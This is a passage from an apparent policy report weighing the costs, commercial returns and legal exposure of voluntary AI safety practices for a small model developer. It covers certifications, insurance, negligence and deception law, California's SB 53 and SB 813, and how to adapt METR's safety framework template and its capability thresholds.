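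Appenzeller and Perault are also writing about legal duties, whereas a company that adopts the practices voluntarily can choose the cheapest ones, set a budget and stop if they don't work. HKS Student Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization Maybe Holding Start-Ups Back* shows how much harder it is to budget when legal rules are unclear. PerceptIn, an autonomous-driving startup, budgeted for a safety driver and a camera, then ran into regulatory obstacles in several countries and had no standard way to budget for them. Voluntary practices would create a similar problem only if customers began to insist on them.

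The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objects to the threshold rather than to the cost of safety work. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* (2025), it warned that flagging models by the cost of their compute could catch harmless systems and miss smaller models that pose real risks. If anything, the warning about smaller models gives some small developers a reason to test.

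In reply to the objection that SB 53 is costly, *SB 53 FAQs* argues that a company already complying with similar laws elsewhere would have little extra to do. The example company may have to prepare technical documentation for the EU anyway, and it could reuse much of that in a safety framework. Defenders of SB 53 also reply that the law exempts startups, but this doesn't help a startup decide whether to adopt the practices voluntarily.

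### What enterprise customers ask for

Large companies usually question a software supplier about security and legal risk before they buy. Mintz expects these questions to cover practices like those in SB 53. Suppliers already pay for AI governance certificates to show buyers, which is the clearest sign that buyers care about it.

Three kinds of assurance are common enough to appear together in sales material. A SOC 2 report is an auditor's account of a supplier's general controls, such as security controls. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing an organisation's AI work. AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), covers AI agents and includes tests of how they behave. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to auditing firms, announced that it had all three and told customers that its agents met the standards of enterprise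 security, legal and procurement teams.

Certification costs much less than a full testing programme. CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost* says most small and medium-sized organisations spend $15,000 to $60,000 on their first certification. TrustAI Consulting's *AI Governance FAQ* gives $15,000 to $50,000 or more for the audit and another $50,000 to $200,000 or more for consultants. It puts later annual audits at about 40% of the first audit's price. Both companies sell services in this market, so their figures are best read as opening quotes. AIUC-1 certification takes roughly four to ten weeks, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

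Schellman (2026), the first auditor AIUC authorised, says procurement slows down when buyers have to assess the risks of AI products themselves. That is a plausible reason to want a common certificate, though Schellman earns money from providing one. Fieldguide's purchase of a certificate is somewhat better evidence, because the company spent its own money expecting customers to care. But its announcement doesn't compare sales before and after certification. A convincing study would compare similar bids with and without a certificate, since successful suppliers may be more likely to buy one.

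A certificate is also worth less if buyers don't trust it. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. The supplier picks its auditor and decides which of its agents to certify. The article compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because claims against certified agents would cost their insurance business money.

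That reply is strongest for failures that happen often enough to affect AIUC's profits soon, and much weaker for rare disasters. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, joined AIUC to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. AICPA's involvement may make buyers more willing to accept the certificate, but it doesn't by itself separate the tester from the insurer.

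None of this shows that customers will pay for a frontier safety framework. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and AIUC-1 certifies a particular agent. AIUC-1 includes societal impact among its six principles, but a buyer who sees the certificate learns mainly whether the agent leaks data, makes things up or takes actions it shouldn't. The certificate doesn't show whether the developer would hold back a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a bank buying a customer service agent may never ask about that.

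*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with severe risks. It argues that independent audits of frontier developers would give customers, investors and insurers a reliable way to check safety claims, and that governments should require such audits when buying AI. It also lists stronger incentives for audits among the most urgent challenges, which suggests that buyers' demand for audits was still weak in January 2026, even for the largest developers. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI, including AIUC, and would benefit from more demand.

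Brundage and colleagues define frontier models as those no more than a year behind the most advanced. The example company's model could be further behind than that, so the company may not be the kind of developer they have in mind. If governments do include audits in their purchasing rules, the company should check whether the rules use that definition before paying for an audit.

### Investors and acquirers

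Investors commonly examine a company before funding it, a process called due diligence, and Mintz advises founders to expect requests for compliance documents earlier than in the past. Some investors worry about cost, but Brookings reports that others treat mature governance as a sign of stability. ElevenLabs, an AI voice company in Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio, paid for AIUC-1 certification and obtained it in February 2026, when it had over $330 million in annual recurring revenue. That is below SB 53's revenue threshold but more than 16 times the example company's revenue, so it is weak evidence of what a much smaller startup can afford. It also doesn't show that ElevenLabs' investors asked for the certificate.

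An acquirer may also want warranties, which are promises in the sale contract that certain statements about the company are true. If one is false, the acquirer can usually claim compensation. Mintz predicts in National Law Review that elements of SB 53 will appear in warranties. Good records would let the example company's owners promise, for instance, that it had tested every model before release. The same promise would be dangerous to give if the company had published a framework and not followed it, so the test logs are worth more in a sale than the policy document.

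Founders can get better evidence than these predictions by asking their existing investors for the due diligence list those investors used in their last three AI deals. If the list covers only data protection and copyright, a framework for catastrophic risks is unlikely to affect the next funding round.

### Insurance

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers (and is unrelated to the ISO behind ISO/IEC 42001), introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The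 second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work.

The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It applies to the use or development of AI, which is the example company's whole business. It also applies to the company's own AI policies and procedures, so a safety framework would not restore the cover, and a claim that the framework was inadequate might itself be excluded.

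Nobody yet knows how widely insurers will use these exclusions. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer who spoke to Insurance Journal, expects most kinds of policy to include one soon, but thinks some insurers may cover AI for a higher premium instead. Fenwick compares this to cyber risk, which ordinary policies covered by default until insurers excluded it and began to sell separate cyber policies.

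If AI takes the same path, insurers will need a way to tell safer companies from riskier ones, and test results could help. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) describes an early example, in which ElevenLabs put its voice agents through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, and insurers then offered a policy covering what the agents do. This is the most direct link so far between a voluntary safety practice and something of financial value. However, the account comes from the company that sells the certification scheme, and a buyer would still have to compare the premium and the cover limit with the cost of certification.

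The policy also concerns everyday mistakes, such as an agent giving a customer the wrong information. Insurers have good reason to start with these mistakes. The broker Gallagher counted 137% more AI-related lawsuits in 2025 than in 2024, according to Insurance Journal, and the largest categories it lists are patents, copyright and personal injury claims such as privacy violations. An insurer would learn little about those claims from tests for biological weapons risk. Before its next renewal, the example company should ask its broker whether the new policy excludes AI and, if so, what evidence would get the exclusion removed.

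### Recruitment

Neither Mintz nor Brookings lists recruitment among the returns. Some engineers may prefer to work for a company that takes safety seriously, which could reduce hiring costs. But if a recruiter charges 25% of a $250,000 salary, or $62,500, the company would have to avoid almost ten such fees a year to recover the programme's $600,000 cost, which is not realistic with 60 staff. Losing an experienced engineer costs more than the recruiter's fee, so avoiding fewer departures would be enough. Adoption also creates a recruitment problem, because the company needs specialist testers whom Anthropic and other large laboratories also want to hire.

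### A break-even for the example company

We assume that the example company hires two people at a full cost of $250,000 a year each and spends $100,000 a year on outside testing. The programme then costs $600,000 a year, which is 3% of the company's $20 million revenue but would be 0.12% for a company with revenue of $500 million. We also assume that the company bids for 40 contracts a year and that each new contract brings in $150,000 after the cost of serving the customer.

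Extra contracts needed = yearly cost ÷ margin per contract

The company needs four extra contracts from its 40 bids, so its win rate must rise by ten percentage points. If it now wins ten bids, it would have to win 14.

Published figures can replace only some of these inputs. The Future Society's estimate for an outside evaluation is close to the assumed $100,000. Its estimate for the whole programme is higher, about $900,000 at an assumed exchange rate of $1.09 to the euro. The table compares four levels of spending. The limited programme consists of an assumed quarter of one employee's time and eight runs of nine general benchmarks at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price.

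| Programme | Cost | Extra contracts, rounded up | Extra wins needed on 40 bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited programme | $98,000 | 1 | 2.5 percentage points |
| ISO/IEC 42001 with consultants, at the top of TrustAI Consulting's stated ranges | $250,000 | 2 | 5 percentage points |
| Two staff and outside testing | $600,000 | 4 | 10 percentage points |
| The Future Society's estimate for one model | $900,000 | 6 | 15 percentage points |

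The margin on each contract matters as much as the programme's cost. At a margin of $50,000 a contract, the $600,000 programme would need 12 extra contracts to cover its cost, and at $300,000 it would need two. If customers stay for three years and each adds $150,000 in margin a year, the company needs only four extra contracts every three years to cover the cost in the long run, though it would lose money at first. The company can find its margins and renewal rates in its accounts.

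Whether the programme pays for itself depends on how many customers would choose differently because of it. The company can't look this up, and none of the certification announcements provides a figure. Safety documents can win a contract only if the customer cares about them. If customers ask about AI safety in ten of the 40 bids, the four extra wins needed to break even must all come from those ten, so the company's success rate there must rise by 40 percentage points. If they ask in only four, the company must win all four, and all four must be bids it would otherwise have lost. If they ask in three or fewer, the $600,000 programme can't pay for itself through new contracts.

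The company can make its own estimate from its last 40 bids. Its sales staff should count how many customers asked about AI safety, note which documents they wanted, and ask the customers it lost whether the answers mattered. They should record requests for general certificates separately from questions about dangerous capabilities. If eight customers wanted ISO/IEC 42001 and none asked about biological or cyber risks, the certificate might pay for itself with two extra contracts, while the tests for severe risks would bring in nothing. The company would then have to base its decision about those tests on what its model might enable someone to do.

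## How adoption changes a company's legal exposure

A company that tests its model and publishes a safety framework creates evidence of how careful it was. In a lawsuit, that evidence can show that the company took reasonable precautions, or that it broke a promise or ignored a known danger. Most of the relevant American legal rules are decades old and apply to companies of every size, but it is much less certain how courts will apply them to AI developers.

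### Negligence and industry custom

A company is negligent if it harms someone by failing to take reasonable care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) sets out the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries that result from their lack of "ordinary care or skill". The rule has no exemption for low revenue or small training runs, so a developer that has no duties under SB 53 can still be negligent. A company that complies with every statute can also be negligent, because courts generally treat statutory duties as a minimum.

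Suppose a criminal uses the example company's open-weight model to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital sues, arguing that the company should have tested the model's hacking abilities before publishing the weights. The company replies that other developers of its size don't run such tests.

Courts accept industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two coal barges sank in a storm while under tow. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the federal appeals judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

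In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P is the reduction in probability. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that causes $200 million in damage, and a $100,000 outside test would halve that chance. The test would prevent an expected loss of 0.0005 × $200 million, or $100,000, equal to its cost. If the risk were any higher, skipping the test would be negligent.

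Courts use the formula to guide their reasoning, and nobody could reliably estimate P in the hospital's case. But the formula doesn't include the company's revenue, and courts generally don't lower the standard for a defendant because it is short of money. Fixed costs are therefore much weaker as a defence to negligence than as an objection to adoption.

Nobody knows yet whether testing for severe risks is customary among smaller developers. Most of the twelve frameworks that METR counted come from companies much larger than the example company. The largest AI companies voluntarily signed the White House accord of September 2026, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that courts could come to treat it as a legal custom. A small company could still argue that the largest companies' practices are not the custom for a business like its own.

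A good safety record would help the company with only one part of the hospital's case. The hospital must also show that the company owed it a duty of care and that the release caused the damage. Courts have not settled whether an open-weight developer owes a duty to the victims of a criminal who downloads its model. Causation may be even harder to prove if the attacker could have used a stronger model from someone else. In California, however, the statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316* bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

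### Safe harbours in Texas, Colorado and California

A safe harbour gives a company more certainty than general negligence law, because legislators specify in advance what will protect the company. But the protection usually covers only certain claims.

Texas's AI law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*. It includes a defence that the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes as a safe harbour for "substantial compliance" with a recognised framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The defence applies when a company follows such a framework and also discovers its own violation through an internal review. It covers only claims under that law, which bans practices such as unlawful discrimination and building AI to encourage self-harm or crime.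 Only the state's attorney general can bring those claims, so the defence would not protect the example company from the hospital's negligence suit.

Colorado no longer offers a comparable benefit. Its 2024 AI act would have required companies that used AI for important decisions about consumers to take reasonable care, which they could have shown by running a risk programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, before the original took effect. The new law starts on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It drops both the duty of reasonable care and the affirmative defences, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset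 on AI Regulation* reports. Older advice that following NIST's framework provides a defence in Colorado is therefore out of date.

California considered a much stronger safe harbour but then removed most of it. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, wanted companies that volunteered for certification by an independent body to get some protection from liability, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Fathom also hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity reduces the incentive to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause.

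The table shows how the protection shrank and how each version would have affected the hospital's case. The May 2025 entry comes from the California Legislature's *SB 813 (McNerney)*, and the entry for the final text comes from GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

| Version of SB 813 | Legal effect | Effect on the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a defence, except to claims of intentional misconduct | A certified company defeats the negligence claim |
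| May 2025 | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless the evidence shows otherwise | The hospital has to overcome the presumption |
| Signed September 2026 | An audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case | The company can cite the audit, and the hospital can dispute what it proves |

The final version of SB 813 probably gives a company little it didn't already have, because a court could admit a careful audit as evidence of reasonable care without the act. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But the state has until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", the auditors it will designate as expert in assessing AI risks.

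It is also unclear which audits will count. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group that opposed the bill, pointed out that the bill doesn't say who identifies a standard or how. The act also defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses controls necessary for compliance with state law, and a below-threshold developer's audit of a purely voluntary framework may not meet that definition. But the clause on lawsuits refers only to "an audit", so the company can reasonably argue that a voluntary audit counts. Until a court rules or the state publishes its standards, a company can't be sure that the audit it pays for will qualify.

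SB 813 doesn't require audits, and it doesn't create liability solely because a company failed to follow one of the standards. The Business Software Alliance wanted it to also bar plaintiffs from using the absence of an audit to establish negligence, but the final text does not. The group predicts that companies will buy audits defensively. Its members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, which have an interest in avoiding audits. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who welcomed the new laws, also told CIO Dive that she expects "more required or expected audits".

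AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, regulates the auditors. It requires California to open a public registry by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell covered AI audits (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It contains no defence for the companies they audit. Each report must describe whether the company followed its own safety protocols within the audit's scope, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. An audit could therefore produce a signed, independent statement that the company broke its own rules, which would be valuable evidence for the hospital.

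### When a broken promise is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices, even by companies far below SB 53's thresholds. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to mislead anyone.

A false claim about a company's own practices can clearly meet this test. In 2014 Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had told users their messages would disappear, even though recipients could easily save them. Snapchat paid no fine, but the settlement order required 20 years of outside monitoring of its privacy programme. A company that breaks such an order can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. State consumer protection laws can add to the exposure, and some let customers who lost money sue the company directly.

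This rule could naturally extend to AI safety promises, but that is still mostly a prediction. The Cato Institute reports the view that the FTC could act against companies that break their commitments under the White House accord. A smaller company's published framework could expose it in the same way. The company might argue that customers didn't care about its policy on biological weapons, and there is little evidence that buyers choose suppliers on that basis. But the FTC presumes that express claims matter to customers, and putting the framework in sales material makes that presumption hard to rebut.

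### When a policy becomes part of a contract

A customer's contract can turn a safety policy into a warranty, most clearly through a clause in which the supplier promises to follow its published framework. If the supplier then skips a test the framework requires, it has broken the contract even if skipping the test was reasonable, because the customer doesn't have to prove negligence. The customer still has to prove its loss to recover more than a nominal sum, and many contracts cap how much it can recover.

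Even without such a clause, a seller's factual statement or promise about goods is an express warranty if it becomes part of the basis of the bargain, under the sales law that nearly every US state has adopted. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty". However, courts have disagreed about when software counts as goods, and the example company's hosting and support look more like services. A contract may also state that it contains the whole agreement, which makes it harder for a customer to rely on a separate web page.

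People who download the weights for free usually accept an open-source licence that disclaims all warranties. The disclaimer would not stop the FTC from bringing a deception case, and it would not bind the hospital, which never accepted the licence.

### The SB 53 penalty for breaking a framework

A large frontier developer faces a more direct penalty under SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if the developer fails to follow its own framework, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The fine can apply even if nobody was harmed or relied on the promise. Only the California Attorney General's office can seek it (California Governor's Office, 2025).

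This penalty does not apply to the example company, or even to a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less. If the example company breaks its framework, anyone bringing a claim needs another legal basis, such as deception, breach of contract or negligence. The maximum fine for one violation equals 5% of the example company's revenue but at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's, so a broken contract could matter more to a small company than the fine does to a large one.

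SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The FTC Act has no equivalent exemption, so an honest mistake about whether a test took place could still be deceptive under federal law.

### Test results as evidence

In a federal lawsuit, each side can demand documents relevant to the claims and proportionate to the case. The hospital could ask for the example company's test results, incident log and internal messages about the release. A court can restrict who sees them, but confidentiality alone rarely justifies withholding them.

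Sending test results to a lawyer doesn't usually protect them from disclosure in a lawsuit. Legal privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A separate rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had directed the work, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. A company that tests every model before release, as its framework requires, would have the same difficulty protecting its results.

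Critical incident reports filed with the state under SB 53 are exempt from public-records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure*. The exemption keeps journalists and competitors from obtaining the reports from the state, but it doesn't stop an injured person from demanding the company's own copy in a lawsuit.

A company that avoids testing may still be liable, because a plaintiff can argue that a reasonable developer would have looked for the danger. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tug owner was held liable even though it did not know about the storm, because its ignorance came from failing to supply radios. The greatest legal risk comes from finding a serious danger and releasing the model without addressing it, because conscious disregard for other people's safety can justify punitive damages, which exceed the victim's actual loss. If the company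 records what it found, what it changed and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable, those documents become its best evidence of reasonable care.

Adopting a safety practice after an accident carries less legal risk than companies may fear. U.S. federal courts don't admit safety improvements made after an injury as evidence that the company was negligent beforehand. The rule doesn't necessarily cover the company's investigation of what went wrong, so a plaintiff might still obtain and use the investigation report.

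### One promise written in two ways

The example company could make a firm promise about cyberattacks, such as "We will not release a model that completes more than 20% of the tasks in our published cyberattack test." Or it could write, "We intend to assess our models for cyber risks as appropriate." Suppose its next model completes 26% of the tasks. The chief executive releases the model anyway because a competitor has just launched a similar one, and a criminal uses the company's model to attack the hospital.

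| | "We will not release a model that…" | "We intend to assess…" |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Serious exposure, because customers relied on a specific statement that proved false | Little exposure, because the company did assess the model |
| Contract that includes the policy | Clear breach | Probably no breach |
| Negligence | The hospital can cite the 26% score and the company's own limit | The hospital can still cite the score |
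| Value to a reader | Predicts the company's decision, and anyone with the weights and the test can check it | Shows little more than that the company has considered cyber risk |

The vague wording reduces the company's legal exposure to customers much more than its exposure to the hospital. Many courts would let a jury consider that the company exceeded its own limit, but they generally don't treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard of care, because that would give companies a reason to set low standards. The score would be evidence under either wording.

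Vague wording also carries some legal risk, because a statement of intention can be deceptive if the company never had the intention. For example, "we intend to assess" is false if the company had no tester, budget or plan when it published the statement. It could also become misleading if the company dropped its plans but left the statement on its website.

The firm version still doesn't commit the company to running the test. A company could release an untested model, then learn from an outsider months later that it scores 26% and that the release broke its promise. A better version would commit the company to run the test before every release and to withhold any model that scores above 20% unless the chief executive records the reasons for an exception and the company publishes them on release day. This promise is weaker than an absolute ban, but readers can still check it, and the company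 can keep it when circumstances change. If the company revises the policy, it should date the change and apply it only to future models, since existing customers may have relied on the old one.

The largest developers often choose vague wording in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether they kept their commitments. The scores reflect what the documents promise, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse.

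SB 53 may encourage this vagueness, because a large developer that writes a precise rule makes its own violations easier to prove. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. A developer below the threshold doesn't face SB 53's penalty for such violations, so it has one less reason to be vague, but it still has to consider its contracts. If its customer agreement says the safety policy is not part of the contract, a buyer who wants to rely on the 20% limit should ask for that limit in the agreement itself.

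## Writing a safety framework that fits a smaller company

The value of a promise like the 20% limit on cyberattack tasks depends on the test behind it and the reason for choosing 20%. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is one starting point. It is a template for developers whose models are well behind the most advanced ones, and the company fills in the blanks, including every threshold. METR calls the template illustrative and says in *Published company policies* that it is not a recommendation.

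### Cheap tests first

The template has a basic stage, which starts immediately, and a fuller stage for more capable models. In the basic stage, the company runs low-cost benchmarks during development and before each release. It can treat a model as safe with respect to catastrophic risks as long as the model stays below a general capability threshold and separate thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and the company hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

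The table shows most of the example tests, with the scores that METR gives for comparison.

| Area | Example test | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | GPT-4o 85.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.3%, o1 91.8% |
| Mathematics | MATH | GPT-4o 76.6% |
| Programming | HumanEval | GPT-4o 91.0% |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ProtocolQA, multiple-choice questions on laboratory procedures | GPT-4o 57.4%, o1-preview 73.1%, human experts 79% |
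| Chemical and biological weapons | BioLP-Bench, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | GPT-4o 20%, o1 33%, human experts 38.4% |
| Cyberattacks | eyeballvul, finding security flaws in real software | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1%, Claude 3 Opus 14.1% |
| AI research | LiveCodeBench, recent programming problems | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

METR wants the company to set the general threshold somewhat below the best models of early 2024, and the others well below both the reference models and human experts. The company moves to the fuller stage if its model reaches any one threshold. The thresholds are deliberately cautious because METR regards simple benchmarks as only a rough guide to dangerous abilities.

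The company also names a role or team to run the tests, publishes the scores with each release and consults an outside auditor every three to six months. It forecasts how much training compute would bring a future model to a threshold. Suppose the example company's previous model used 10^24 FLOP and scored 30% on a biology test, and its current one used 5×10^24 FLOP and scored 40%. If each fivefold increase in compute adds ten points, a model trained with 2.5×10^25 FLOP would reach a threshold of 50%. Two results are a weak basis for a forecast, but the company could still use it to budget for more testing before it pays for a run of that size.

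A company that wants to match California's SB 53 needs to change how it defines a catastrophe if it starts from METR's suggestion, which is that the term might mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The law's definition starts at far fewer casualties.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Crossing a threshold obliges the company to find out whether the model has a hazardous ability, such as helping someone without specialist training make a biological weapon. It doesn't by itself stop a release. The company looks for tasks that any model with that ability could do. If the model reliably fails them, the company can rule the ability out.

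The failure counts only if the company has tried hard to make the model succeed. METR expects roughly as much effort as a malicious person with the model's weights and code might make, which could include fine-tuning the model on harmful tasks and connecting it to useful tools. An outside organisation and an internal committee then review the report. If they can't rule out the ability, the company must add the safeguards the framework specifies, or halt development and release until it has.

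In the fuller stage, the company repeats this evaluation for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated. Effective compute is the number of training operations, adjusted for improvements in training methods. The example company's next model might use 10^25 FLOP, twice the raw compute of its current one. If a better method also halved the operations needed for the same performance, the effective compute would be four times as high, and the company would have to test again. It would also have to repeat the evaluation at least every six months, because better tools and prompts can make an existing model more capable without retraining.

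The fuller stage also requires a named person responsible for the evaluations and safeguards, a yearly outside audit of whether the company follows its policy, and a way for staff to report breaches anonymously. A small company could reasonably put off the audit until this stage, but it has no reason to delay naming the responsible person, which costs almost nothing. At a company of 60 people, that person should not be the one who sets release dates.

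### The reference scores are out of date

METR's baseline is early 2024, and the newest model in its tables is o1, from December 2024. A small developer with a competitive model in late 2026 would probably cross several thresholds the first time it ran the tests. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that MAI-Thinking-1, which uses 35 billion parameters for each token, scored 87.7% on LiveCodeBench. METR's reference score is 48.8%. The two scores come from different sets of problems, so the exact difference means little, but it is too large for the choice of problems alone to explain. Microsoft is not a small company, but startups also train models of roughly this size. Reflection's Beam, for example, uses fewer parameters for each token.

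If the example company filled in the blanks with scores from early 2024, it would probably enter the fuller stage on the day it adopted the framework. It would then need an outside body to approve a safety case (a structured argument that the next model will be safe) before training that model, even though nothing yet suggested that its current model was dangerous. A company can't use thresholds that every competitive model crosses to decide which models need closer attention.

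A framework is worthless if the company simply raises each threshold until its own model passes. Each threshold needs a justification that would still hold if the model had scored ten points higher.

### Choosing new reference models and tests

A company can raise its general threshold as evidence accumulates that stronger models are safe, because that threshold compares the model with others that people have already tested and used. The company should raise a hazard threshold only if it learns something new about the harm itself, not because a better model has been released elsewhere. For example, it might find that people with access to a model at that level still fail at the dangerous task.

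METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides a more recent reference point for biological weapons. It is a longer template for a frontier developer, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It names Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers decided as a precaution that the models might have reached a dangerous level of capability in biology. METR presumes that any model with similar scores on biological tests has reached that level too, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants, shows otherwise.

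A smaller company could set its biology threshold a fixed distance below the lowest of those three models' scores on the same test. The models would be old by late 2026, but they would still be the right references because the company chose them for the risks their developers could not rule out, not for their ranking.

For cyberattacks and AI research, the longer template measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. It reaches the AI research threshold if it succeeds half the time on machine learning projects of at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. These definitions don't change when other companies release better models. Eight-hour tasks are expensive to build and run, so a small company could use one-hour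 tasks as an early warning. If the model fails most of those, it will almost certainly fail the longer ones.

The company also needs tests hard enough to distinguish between strong models. GPT-4o already scored 91% on HumanEval, which leaves little room to measure improvement in stronger models. The tests should also measure the particular danger, because general rankings can mislead. Claude 3 Opus scored one point higher at finding security flaws than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is newer and generally stronger. The difference may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a generally stronger model must also be better at hacking.

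Comparisons are fair only if the company runs the test in the same way. The ProtocolQA scores for GPT-4o and o1-preview come from asking each question 32 times and taking the most common answer. A company that asks each question once and compares its result with those scores would make its own model look weaker than it is. The same applies to LiveCodeBench, where METR's figure covers only problems from April to June 2024.

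Short tests also produce unreliable results. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and the company's model would correctly answer 55% of a very large set of similar questions. On a test of 100 questions, it would score below 50% about one time in seven, and the company would wrongly conclude that the model was under the threshold. With 400 questions, this would happen about one time in fifty. A company that can find only a short test should lower the threshold to compensate.

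A low score on a cheap test is more informative than a high one. A model that can't spot mistakes in a laboratory procedure is unlikely to be much help in making a weapon, but one that can may still be of little help, because the work also takes materials and practical skill. As small models improve, more of them will score well on cheap tests, and their developers will have to find other evidence.

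### Relying on another developer's evaluation

Another company's published evaluation can sometimes supply that evidence. METR's pre-frontier template allows a developer to argue that its model lacks an ability by comparing the model's general capabilities with those of a model that has already been evaluated. If a stronger model couldn't do the dangerous task, a weaker one probably can't either. For a company that can't afford biologists, this may be the only practical way to rule out a biological risk. The table shows when the argument works for the example company.

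| What the other developer found | The example company's model | Can the company rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Its model failed the key tasks, even without its safeguards | Scores lower on every relevant test | Yes |
| Its model failed the key tasks, even without its safeguards | Scores lower on general tests, but the company trained it on virology papers | Not for biology |
| Its model failed, but only with its safeguards switched on | Scores lower on every relevant test | No |
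| Its model may have the ability, but its safeguards are strong enough | Scores lower on every relevant test | No |

Safeguards matter when comparing test results because a model that refuses to answer scores the same as one that doesn't know the answer. METR's reference scores for o1 and o1-preview on the biology tests come from versions that already had safety measures, so the models' underlying ability may have been higher. Anyone who downloads the example company's model can train the refusals out of it, so the company should test its model without refusals and compare it with another model tested in the same condition.

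The last row of the table probably covers many evaluations of leading models. A developer may conclude that it can safely offer a model because it monitors users and blocks dangerous requests. That conclusion depends on those safeguards, so a company that plans to publish weights can't rely on it. An evaluation of any of METR's three biology reference models can show the example company the capability level at which danger may begin, but not that a somewhat weaker model is safe.

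The best comparison is often with another open-weight model, because the company can download it and run both models on the same questions with the same settings. The company should record which report it relied on, both models' scores and the date. It should review the comparison after six months, since new tools may have made both models more capable than when the other developer tested its model.

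### What changes when the weights are public

Most of the safeguards in METR's longer template, such as identity checks on users who want advanced biological or cyber help, monitoring for misuse and output filters, require the developer to control the service that provides the model. The template therefore rules out open release for a model that reaches its biological threshold.

Removing hazardous chemical and biological material from the training data is a safeguard that still works after a model's weights are published. METR lists it as a way to keep a model below the threshold. It suits open weights better than refusals do, because someone who wants to restore the missing knowledge has to find the material and train the model on it.

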